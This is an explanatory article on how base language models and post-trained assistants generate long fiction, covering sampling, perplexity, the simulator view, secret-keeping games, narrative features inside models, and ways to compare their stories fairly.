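# How base language models and tuned assistants behave in long simulated stories

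## What are base models, tuned assistants and simulated narratives?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from language models in two phases. Pre-training produces a *base model*, which has learned to continue web pages, books, code and other documents. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. This second phase, called post-training, produces a *tuned assistant*.

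Base models and tuned assistants can both write fiction. A *simulated narrative* is a story whose events and characters come from a model's output, with or without a person steering. Examples include a 200-word bedtime story, a novel, and a text adventure in which a person types what the hero does and the model writes the rest. Writers on the subject often call the model the *simulator* and the people in its text *simulated characters*, which distinguishes the program from the characters whose lines it generates.

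### Tokens and the context window

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Alibaba's Qwen team lists a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens for one of its Qwen3.5 models. At each position in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pre-training adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This objective doesn't directly measure truth, helpfulness or good storytelling.

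Predicting the next word is still a demanding objective. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. To predict the next word well, a model has to have followed the clues. The article also describes a small trial with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Given 143 words of a more recent piece by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the model named Lee as the author but imitated him poorly when it continued the piece. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that recognizing a writer and imitating them are separate abilities.

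The *context window* is the text the model can take into account when it predicts the next token. In a long story, it has to hold the opening instructions and everything written so far, because text outside it has no influence on what comes next. Windows have grown quickly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with a window of about 65,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel in English. The V4 models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, have a window of one million tokens.

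A model with a large context window doesn't necessarily use it well. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page reports results from a test of finding particular items in 128,000 tokens of text. The largest model in the Gemma 4 family scored 66.4% and the smallest scored 19.1%, although both can take in a text of that length.

### Sampling

A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. The program adds that token to the text, runs the model again and picks another. A long story takes many thousands of these picks, and the resulting text is called the *continuation*.

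Suppose the text so far is "The captain opened the" and, for simplicity, only four tokens can follow. The column for temperature 1 shows the model's unadjusted probabilities, which are invented for this example.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| letter | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| hatch | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
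| violin | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

*Temperature* controls how predictable the choice is. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the door about two times in three, and at 2 it picks the violin about one time in eight.

*Nucleus sampling* removes the least likely tokens from the list. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines it as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to more than a chosen number p, setting all other probabilities to zero, and rescaling those that remain. If p is 0.9, "door" and "letter" are not enough, because their probabilities sum to only 0.80. Adding "hatch" brings the total to 0.95, so the sampler keeps those three and drops "violin".

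*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced nucleus sampling, found that searching for the most probable sequence works badly for open-ended writing, producing text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Sampling from all possible tokens had a different problem, because it sometimes picked one of the many very unlikely tokens, which were unreliable. The risk of picking a bad token grows with the length of the text. If bad tokens have a combined chance of 1% at each step, a passage of 100 tokens avoids them all about 37% of the time, and a passage of 1,000 tokens almost never does.

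*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) points out that random sampling reduces repetition without fixing its cause in the model's training. Those results come from models of 2019 to 2021, and current practice restricts sampling less. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1, a p of 0.95 and a limit of the 64 most likely tokens. For running V4 locally, DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1 and a p of 1, which excludes no tokens.

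### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

The same probabilities can measure how well a model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. The text's *negative log-likelihood* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. Pre-training lowers this quantity, averaged over an enormous number of documents.

Say the captain's sentence really continued "door and". The model gave "door" a probability of 0.5, and after "door" it gave "and" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms:

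−ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.303

That is 1.151 per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of this per-token figure. Here it is about 3.2, so the model did about as well as someone guessing among three equally likely tokens each time. If the sentence had instead continued with "violin" at 0.05 and then "and" at 0.2 again, the sum would have been 4.605 and the perplexity 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but it doesn't measure literary quality, since a good story contains sentences that nobody would have guessed.

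### From base model to assistant

Base models are awkward to use. Understanding AI notes that one might follow "What's the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of questions are common on the web. Early users worked around this by writing the prompt as a script, with the label "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it. The base model then wrote the answer, but went on to invent the user's next question. Post-training makes the model write the assistant's part by default. It usually has several stages, each of which rewards something different.

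*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text to example dialogues, so the model learns to imitate the answers in them.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank responses. It trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

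*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers to one prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

*Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks* rewards answers that pass an automatic test, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. No such test exists for a convincing character or a satisfying ending. Automatic tests can check a story's word count or whether it includes a required phrase, but little else.

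Olmo 3 is a useful example because its makers published every step. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one using 100 billion tokens of selected material and one that lengthened the context window. Ettinger and colleagues then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. For the 32-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one weight), producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. For the ordinary chat version, the team also adjusted answer lengths in the DPO data to encourage concise replies, which suit most questions better than they suit writing a novel.

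How deeply post-training changes a model is an open question. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything in pre-training, and the later stages mainly teach format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. So the base models already had most of the information, and post-training changed how the models used it in their answers. The study tested only judgments about texts, so it doesn't show whether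 the same holds for invented characters.

### The chat template

A tuned assistant still continues a single string of text. The *chat template* is the set of fixed markers that divides this string into turns. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and another opens the assistant's. Chat software inserts these markers without showing them to the user. The model then generates the lines of the Assistant, which on some accounts is a character that the model simulates. In the instructions for Gemma 4, the sample call to the base model contains only the words "Once upon a time,", while the sample call to the tuned model puts a request for a joke inside messages with labelled roles.

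The responses in this illustration are invented. The opening is "By the time the ferry left, Osman had counted the goats twice and come up one short both times."

A base model receives this sentence as part of a page and continues the page. It might continue with "He said nothing to his brother, who was asleep against the fuel drums and who had, after all, been the one to tie the gate." If sampled again, the same model might treat the sentence as the first in a list of writing prompts and add nine more. Both are plausible continuations of a document that begins this way.

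A tuned assistant receives the sentence inside a user's turn, so it has to infer what the user wants. It might reply, "What a great hook! The missing goat raises questions straight away. Here's one way the story could continue." It might then write a scene and offer to make the next one funnier or darker. If the user asks for only the story, the assistant will usually leave out the remarks, and a reader might not be able to tell which kind of model wrote it.

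### Which base models can the public use?

In late 2026 the strongest public systems are all tuned assistants, and the companies that make them mostly don't release the base models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so people can use GPT or Claude without having a copy of the model.

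OpenAI used to sell access to base models. In *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023), the company labeled its interface for continuing plain text "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. It offered davinci-002 as the replacement for the larger GPT-3 base models. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page now lists that model as deprecated, with training data that stops in September 2021. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third parties* recalls that OpenAI also gave outsiders the base version of GPT-4 freely on request, but that most people didn't care for it because the assistant was so much more useful.

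Researchers therefore rely on open-weight families such as Llama 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, whose trained weights anyone can download. Newer base models are also public. DeepSeek released base versions of both V4 models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Google DeepMind publishes Gemma 4 in pre-trained and tuned variants, and Qwen offers a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model intended for research and further training, not direct conversation.

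Even open developers don't always release base models. Qwen3 32B has no public base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi-K2-Base*, but the page for its larger successor, *Kimi K3*, describes only a tuned model that always reasons before it answers. Low demand may be part of the reason. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the download counter showed 11,400 for DeepSeek's larger V4 base model and 2.97 million for its tuned version.

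The word "base" has also become less exact. According to *Trinity Large*, a post by the open-model company Arcee AI, most base releases have some instruction data mixed in. Olmo 3's developers, for example, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage before post-training. Qwen trained the chat template's markers into its Qwen3.5 base model. A comparison that starts from such a model can miss part of what assistant-style training does. Arcee AI released TrueBase for researchers who want to avoid this problem. It is a 400-billion-parameter checkpoint pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data.

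## How does a base model produce characters and a story?

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, yet the text it writes contains characters who want things, keep secrets and work against each other. The best-known account of how this happens is the *simulator view*, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022.

janus compared a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws fix how a thrown ball moves from one moment to the next, but they have no stake in where it lands. In a simulated narrative, the text so far is the state of the world, and the model is the rule that moves it forward by one token. The characters are things that appear in the story along the way.

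On this view, goals belong to the characters and not necessarily to the model. A smuggler in a thriller can plan a route, bribe an official or even start to suspect that he is in a simulation, while the same model generates the guard who is trying to catch him. Pre-training favors neither character because it scores the model on how well it predicts existing documents, not on how the characters fare. In those documents, clever villains overlook things and decent people fail.

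*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the same distinction, mainly for base models. It argues on philosophical rather than experimental grounds that a convincingly portrayed character can appear to have beliefs and goals, while the underlying simulator has none.

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a similar position by asking how a program trained only on text could learn anything about why people write. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model can infer what sort of agent probably produced the text so far, and that this inference shapes what it generates. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few authors believe rutabagas are sentient, but this one apparently does. To predict the rest, the model as a whole needs no opinion about rutabagas, but it does have to work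 out what else such a person would believe.

### The mixture formula

The idea fits in one line:

p(next | text) = Σₕ p(next | h, text) × p(h | text)

Here h is a guess about what document this is, who wrote it and who is in it. The term p(h | text) is the probability of that guess given the words so far, and p(next | h, text) is the probability of the next token if the guess is right. The formula multiplies the two for each guess and adds up the results. This is a standard rule of probability, but it is a further claim that a well-trained model behaves roughly as if it were computing this sum. The model doesn't have to store a list of guesses to do so.

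At first, the sentence about Osman's goats could belong to a novel or to a list of writing prompts. Once the sampler produces the line about his sleeping brother, a list becomes unlikely. Each new sentence is evidence about what kind of document this is, even though the model generated it.

Andreas gives a toy example of an encyclopedia with equal numbers of articles by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type isn't given in the text. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap, and that authors pick statements at random from what they believe.

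| Article so far | Type A | Type B | Type O | Chance that a B statement comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| One A statement | 67% | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| Two A statements | 80% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Five A statements | 97% | 0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Five A statements, then one B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

After one A statement, type A is twice as likely as type O, because a type A author always writes A statements and a type O author writes them half the time. This ratio doubles with each further A statement. So an article that opens with an A statement by chance will probably continue with A statements, even though the model started with no particular author.

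In the last row, one stray B statement rules out both consistent authors and leaves only the one who contradicts himself, so half of the statements from then on will be B. Real text is never this clear-cut, but the same logic suggests that a slip in a long story can make further slips more likely, because it is evidence that the writer is careless.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of this kind, each ten statements long. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and 36% only with type O. A simple classifier identified the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent the hidden author's type, and that representation affected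 what it generated. This setup, with only three types of author, is far simpler than the web.

### The implied author

In fiction, h includes the characters and the kind of writer who would tell their story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a short example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that David has waited his whole career for that job and is quietly pursuing it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference, which leaves her with little chance.

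To continue this passage well, a model has to keep Linda's beliefs separate from David's. It also has to write like someone who knows more than either of them, reveals David's secret to the reader early, and reports the betrayal in a flat, businesslike tone. Marks and colleagues call this writer the story's implicit author. Literary scholars usually say *implied author*, meaning the kind of writer that a text suggests. The implied author need not be the narrator. David could tell the story himself and insist that the reference was fair, and readers would still sense a writer behind him who expects them not to believe it.

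The implied author affects what happens next as much as the characters do. The passage reads a bit like a case study from a business course, so it could plausibly continue with a question about conflicts of interest. If it had opened with Linda rereading the reference in a parked car, a confrontation or a long silence would be more likely. Whether David gets the job depends more on what this kind of writer tends to do with people like him than on how good his plan is.

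### Twenty questions and characters' secrets

Shanahan and colleagues imagine a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and a person tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human in the chatbot's role would settle on an object, say a key, and answer every question with it in mind. The chatbot has only the conversation, which includes the request to think of an object but doesn't specify one.

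The chatbot can still play well, because its answers only need to fit the earlier ones. Answering that the object isn't alive rules out cats and oak trees, and answering that it fits in a pocket rules out pianos. After ten answers, a handful of objects might remain. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names one of these, perhaps a key. If the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a coin, which fits all the answers equally well. A player who had chosen a key at the start would say "key" every time.

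A character's secrets are also undecided until the text settles them. If a base model writes a detective story whose clues fit both the nephew and the doctor, the nephew may be guilty in one sample of the final chapter and the doctor in another. Neither ending reveals a culprit fixed in advance, because the earlier text left both possibilities open. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the possible continuations as a tree that branches at every point, so a user can always go back and follow another branch.

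Several groups have since tested this with real games, though on tuned assistants, not base models. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs per question. If a model picks a number before each question and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1. Seven of the models never said yes, so their total was 0. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, but this looks like a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

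Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After every turn they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number the model had chosen. GPT-4o's reported choice changed at 43% of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed at every turn. But a second model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in either model's answers during the game.

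Luo and colleagues interpret these changes as an internal belief that drifts. Shkolnikov (2026) disagrees in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Asking about the secret adds words to the text, so the reply shows which number the model favors after the question, not what it had settled on earlier. Shkolnikov proposes running identical games at temperature 0 up to the reveal and sampling only the last answer at a higher temperature. If the numbers differ, the model must have chosen in that last step. This objection seems right, and it supports Shanahan and colleagues' account, since a secret that never existed can't drift. But it doesn't prove that models never choose a secret in advance. Shkolnikov accepts that a model's internal state could hold such a choice, and says finding one would require evidence from inside the network.

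There is also a mathematical limit. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows that a player who sees only the public conversation can't guarantee to stay consistent with a fixed word while keeping it secret. Suppose that "cat" and "car" both fit the board and someone guesses the letter T. The correct reply depends on the word, but the conversation so far is identical in both cases, so each reply has the same probability whichever word was chosen. Reasoning models have the same limit in an ordinary chat, because the software discards their hidden reasoning between turns.

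Baldelli and colleagues also tested a role closer to fiction, in which the model plays a patient whose hidden illness a medical student tries to diagnose. Standard chat models failed to stick to one illness, and larger models did no better. Models that could keep private notes from turn to turn were consistent. An author's outline that names the murderer, placed before chapter one, would be the equivalent of these notes for a base model writing a mystery.

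A missing secret matters less in a story than in Hangman. Readers see only the text, so a mystery can be fair to them even if the culprit wasn't decided until the last chapter. But every new sentence has to fit all the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. On average it contradicted itself after about 75 questions, and it finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. When they reminded it of the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, that figure rose only to 27.5%. So most of these failures had a cause other than the lack of a fixed object.

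### Narrative mechanisms inside base models

These games test only what models say, but other experiments look for traces of h inside the network. Andreas describes an early one from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it classified reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Holding that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews.

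In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi and colleagues searched three small base models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) for parts that were more active on more story-like texts. They scored thousands of short texts for how story-like they were, averaging ratings for agency (people who act and feel), events in sequence, and a world that readers can imagine. The clearest results came from *features*, which are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from the network. In Llama, 1,211 features qualified, about 0.1% of the total.

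Liu and colleagues switched these features off to test whether they affected the models' predictions. All three models got worse at predicting text, and the more story-like the text, the worse they got. Switching off the same number of random features did not produce this pattern.

Next, they gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts that differed only in the genre requested, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". The topics ranged from objects to emotions and conflicts. With no features turned off, Llama's stories scored 4.05 out of 5 for agency and its explanations scored 1.78. Turning off the story features lowered the agency score of Llama's output by 1.53 points on average, while turning off random features lowered it by 0.06. For Gemma, the drops were 1.86 and 0.36.

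One prompt asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle. Normally it wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the agency features, it wrote a repair guide that began by describing the job as "a task that requires patience". Without the event features, it still wrote about a character, a boy named John with a flat tire, but he only wanted to ride his bike and nothing happened.

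Agency seems to matter most, because switching off the agency features damaged the sequence of events even more than switching off the event features did. Switching off the world-building features had no specific effect on world-building. Some of the features seem to respond to punctuation at the ends of sentences, so part of what Liu and colleagues found may be the surface style of stories.

These results fit the mixture formula fairly well. The models contain features that distinguish a story about someone from an explanation, and switching them off pushes the output towards explanation. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether strengthening these features would turn an explanation into a story. They studied whole sets of features in small models and short texts, so the experiment doesn't show how a model keeps Linda separate from David, or whether it does so for 300 pages.

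### Objections to the simulator view

A common complaint is that the view adds little to the statement that models predict the next token. For example, saying that a model wrote a cruel line "because it was simulating a cruel person" just repeats the observation.

Defenders of this view reply that "next-token prediction" leaves out the content of the training text, which comes from a huge number of people with different aims. A change to the opening can therefore change the personality, knowledge and goals of whoever appears next. A program that looks ahead need not change in this way. AlphaZero, which plays chess by exploring possible moves, will try to win rather than imitate Magnus Carlsen if someone gives it the first 20 moves of a Carlsen game. The view also corrects the older habit of treating every AI system as an agent with one set of goals. It is useful for predicting what a base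 model will do with a given opening, but it explains little until researchers can measure or change the hidden author directly, as Andreas did in the toy encyclopedia.

A second objection is that the formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network only approximates one. Andreas opens with an example from a tuned version of GPT-3 from 2022. Given the prompt "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died," the model repeated the sentence, then explained that grilled cheese was her favorite food and that she always made it for the narrator as a child. The tone suits a grieving son or daughter, but no such person would contradict themselves this way. Andreas suspects that failures of this kind, in which the model loses track of what the supposed author believes, explain much of the poor text that models produced. He therefore claims only that models sometimes form partial, approximate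 pictures of an author. Current models are much better, but the contradictions in the guessing games have the same form.

Other critics object to the word "simulator" because it suggests that the model runs a copy of the writer's mind. Some text can't be predicted that way. For example, a web page might print a scrambled code and then the password that produced it. The writer had the password from the start, but the model has only the code and would have to unscramble it to predict the password.

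Most defenders accept this and say that the view describes the text a model produces, not how the model works internally. A weather program can learn from past records that a certain pattern brings rain, without calculating how the air moves. Similarly, a model could write a convincing widow without containing anything that works like a widow's mind. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network represents its characters explicitly.

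If the view makes no claims about what happens inside the network, it can't establish that the model has no goals of its own. It does support the weaker claim that a character's goals are poor evidence about the model's. Pre-training gives a model no obvious reason to develop goals, which is a decent argument that it has none, but not proof. That argument is weaker for tuned assistants, because reinforcement learning rewards whole answers for their results.

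## How can a base model and a tuned assistant be compared fairly?

There are two main ways to compare a base model with a tuned assistant. *Scoring* measures how well each model predicts the same human-written story. In *generation*, each model writes its own story, which people or programs then judge. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Scoring human stories

To score a story, a program calculates its negative log-likelihood or perplexity under each model. This involves no sampling, so the score doesn't depend on chance, and it needs no judge. It also works on a whole novel, if the text fits in the context window. A researcher could delete chapter one and check whether the model gets worse at predicting chapter twenty. If it does, the model had been using chapter one.

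When a model is scored on an existing novel, it always predicts from the human author's text, never from its own. Suppose it predicts the name "Anna" for the heroine's sister where the book has "Ruth". Its score drops a little on that token, but its next prediction is based on the book's text, with "Ruth" in place. If the model were writing the story itself, "Anna" would stay and affect everything after it. So a good score on a novel doesn't show that the model could write one.

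Scoring models by the probability they give to a human-written story also favors base models, because pre-training optimizes almost exactly that. A tuned assistant might give a good sentence a low probability only because it gives another good sentence a very high one. A worse score shows that tuning has moved the model away from human text, but not that it writes worse. The story also has to be newer than both models' training data, or one of them may have memorized it. If the models divide text into tokens differently, their scores have to be compared per character or per word.

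*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) combines the two designs. It had models continue professional short stories, then used each model to measure the uncertainty of its own continuation and of the human original. Uncertainty was consistently lower for the models' text, and the gap was significantly larger for tuned models than for their base versions. Higher uncertainty also went with higher quality scores, up to a point. But in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that people rating 200 short stories slightly preferred those with lower perplexity, so uncertainty is a poor substitute for reader ratings.

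### Having both models write

Having models write stories can show whether the stories hold together, reach an ending or wander off. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison. They took 3,353 human short stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website, and cut each one at four points. Four 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 then continued every opening five times. These were the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. All four share the same pre-training, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between one company's model and another's.

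The continuations became more uniform in topic, emotion and style as post-training went on. How much of this is due to training depends on several details of the setup.

### Prompts

The base model received only the opening of the story. The tuned versions received it inside a chat template, with instructions to act as a fiction writer, keep the same voice and finish the story near a given word count. The base and tuned models therefore differed in both training and prompt.

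Li and colleagues checked this by giving the base model the instructions too, as plain text. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Writer and prompt | Style variance between stories (human = 1) | Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity | Unevenness of topic shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human author | 1.00 | 41% | 0.101 |
| Base model, opening only | 3.02 | 79% | 0.093 |
| Base model, with instructions | 0.70 | 69% | 0.100 |
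| Final tuned model, with instructions | 0.37 | 21% | 0.079 |

For style, the instructions alone produced almost nine-tenths of the drop from 3.02 to 0.37. Someone who compared only the second and fourth rows would wrongly attribute the whole drop to post-training. For emotion, the instructions produced about a sixth of the drop, and for topic shifts they produced none. They had little effect on style in the other two collections. The prompt's effect therefore depends on the stories and the measure.

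The table lacks a fourth combination, in which the tuned model is given only the opening and no chat template. Without it, we can't tell whether the tuned model writes differently because of its weights or because the template puts it in the role of the Assistant.

### Sampling settings

Using the same temperature for both models doesn't make them equally random. In the earlier example of the captain, the base model gave "door" a probability of 0.50 and "violin" 0.05. Suppose a tuned version gives "door" 0.90, "letter" 0.08, "hatch" 0.015 and "violin" 0.005. It would need a temperature of 2 to pick "violin" about as often as the base model does at a temperature of 1.

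Li and colleagues used a p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1.2 for every version, and that temperature is fairly high for a base model. The base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences. That is about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human authors. This suggests that some of the output wasn't ordinary prose, and the temperature may be part of the reason. A fairer test would try several temperatures and report the results for all of them. It could also give each model the setting that works best for it, which is closer to how people use these models.

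### Selection

People who show off a base model's writing often generate many continuations and keep the best. Suppose that 20% of a base model's continuations are good and 80% of an assistant's are. If a person keeps the best of ten from each model, the one they keep will be good 89% of the time for the base model and practically always for the assistant, so the gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 11.

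In a long story, someone who chooses the next passage every 100 words has made 100 choices by 10,000 words and is partly the author. This may be a good way to write fiction, but it doesn't measure what the model does alone.

Excluding failed stories is a less obvious kind of selection. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) compares methods for writing stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, and scores a story only if it is complete and close to the target length. This rule is reasonable for comparing systems that mostly succeed, but in a comparison with a base model it could remove the stories in which the base model stopped early or drifted into a different document.

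### Short samples

The model continuations in Li and colleagues' experiment averaged between about 450 and 760 words, and each followed a human-written opening that made up at least 40% of the story. Li and colleagues think the opening constrains the tone, so they expect larger differences in longer or freer writing, a plausible but untested prediction.

Some problems rarely appear in short samples. If a model contradicts itself about once every 5,000 words, a 600-word sample has an 11% chance of containing a contradiction, while a 10,000-word story has an 86% chance. The real difference is probably larger, because a longer story contains more facts to contradict.

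Unequal text lengths can also distort a measurement. Before any correction, the base model's style varied about six times as much between stories as the human authors' did. When Li and colleagues based the estimate on eight sentences from every text, this ratio fell to 2.5 for the base model and from 0.52 to 0.29 for the final tuned model. The base model still varied more than the tuned one, but much of its apparent variety had come from averaging over fewer sentences.

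### Base models that have read chatbots

The training data of recent base models includes a lot of text by and about AI assistants. In an undated LessWrong post, *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant*, the author gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a single line announcing a conversation between a human and an assistant named Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. None of these models existed when DeepSeek collected its training data. The author generated 50 continuations for each name, at temperature 1 and up to 2,000 tokens long.

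Many of the outputs were incoherent, and some turned into stories or research papers about AI, but plenty were recognizable chats. The simulated assistants answered questions in numbered steps, praised vague theories and offered emotional support. One Claude character rejected an accusation of fascism, saying that it had no political views and that Anthropic had made it "helpful, harmless, and honest". In some conversations the supposed human was clearly another chatbot, and the author concludes that the web contains many transcripts of chatbots talking to each other.

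The experiment shows that this base model could already play the Assistant at least some of the time. It doesn't show how often an assistant's habits appear in ordinary fiction, because the author picked the published examples by hand and the opening line specified an AI. Comparing a base model that can already play the Assistant with its tuned version measures what post-training adds to that existing ability. Li and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem, because Olmo 3's base model was trained on instruction data.

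An older base model was trained on little machine-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes davinci-002 as the last model without training data from earlier language models and reports that its style was very close to human writing. But the base version of the newer Llama 3.1 was the closest overall, so training on machine-written text doesn't necessarily make a base model's style less human.

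### Measuring variety

Tuning might make each story better while making all of them more alike, so a comparison needs to measure variety across many stories. The simplest measures count *n-grams*, which are runs of n words. For example, distinct-2 divides the number of different two-word runs by the total number. "The dog saw the dog" has four two-word runs, but "the dog" appears twice, so only three are different and the score is 3/4. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common phrases recur, so the texts being compared should be the same length. It also doesn't detect when two stories tell the same plot in different words.

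*MAUVE* compares a collection of model texts with a collection of human ones. It converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. It then groups similar texts into clusters and compares the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The standard program reads only the first 1,024 tokens of each text, so it would ignore most of a long story.

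A low MAUVE score could mean that the model writes strange text or that it writes only a few kinds of normal text. *Precision* and *recall* distinguish these problems. Precision is the share of the model's texts that resemble human ones, and recall is the share of the variety in human texts that the model covers. If there were ten equally common kinds of human story, an assistant that wrote only two of them, always convincingly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. A base model that covered eight kinds but produced nonsense a third of the time would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%.

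The *Vendi Score* needs no human texts. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from the way ecologists count species. It estimates how many different items a collection effectively contains. For N stories, K is a table of the similarities between every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Dividing K by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

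VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When the stories fall into groups of identical copies, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the collection. For example, two pairs of identical stories give two eigenvalues of ½. The entropy is ln 2, and its exponential is 2.

| Four stories | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Entropy | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
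| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| All unrelated | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1.39 | 4 |

The score depends on how the program measures similarity. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections of Wikipedia sentences whose variety was controlled. The Vendi Score ranked the collections fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, and Graph Entropy did best, at 0.88. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than both. Embeddings designed to capture style could not detect differences in subject matter. The study tested only single sentences, so the same ranking may not hold for whole stories.

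The Vendi Score also measures variety, not quality, so four pages of unrelated gibberish could score close to 4. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) extends the formula to include a quality score for each item, but for fiction someone still has to supply those scores.

### How reliable are model judges?

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a tuned model to judge stories instead. This is especially risky when comparing a base model with a tuned assistant, because a judge that gives higher scores to text like its own will favor the assistant.

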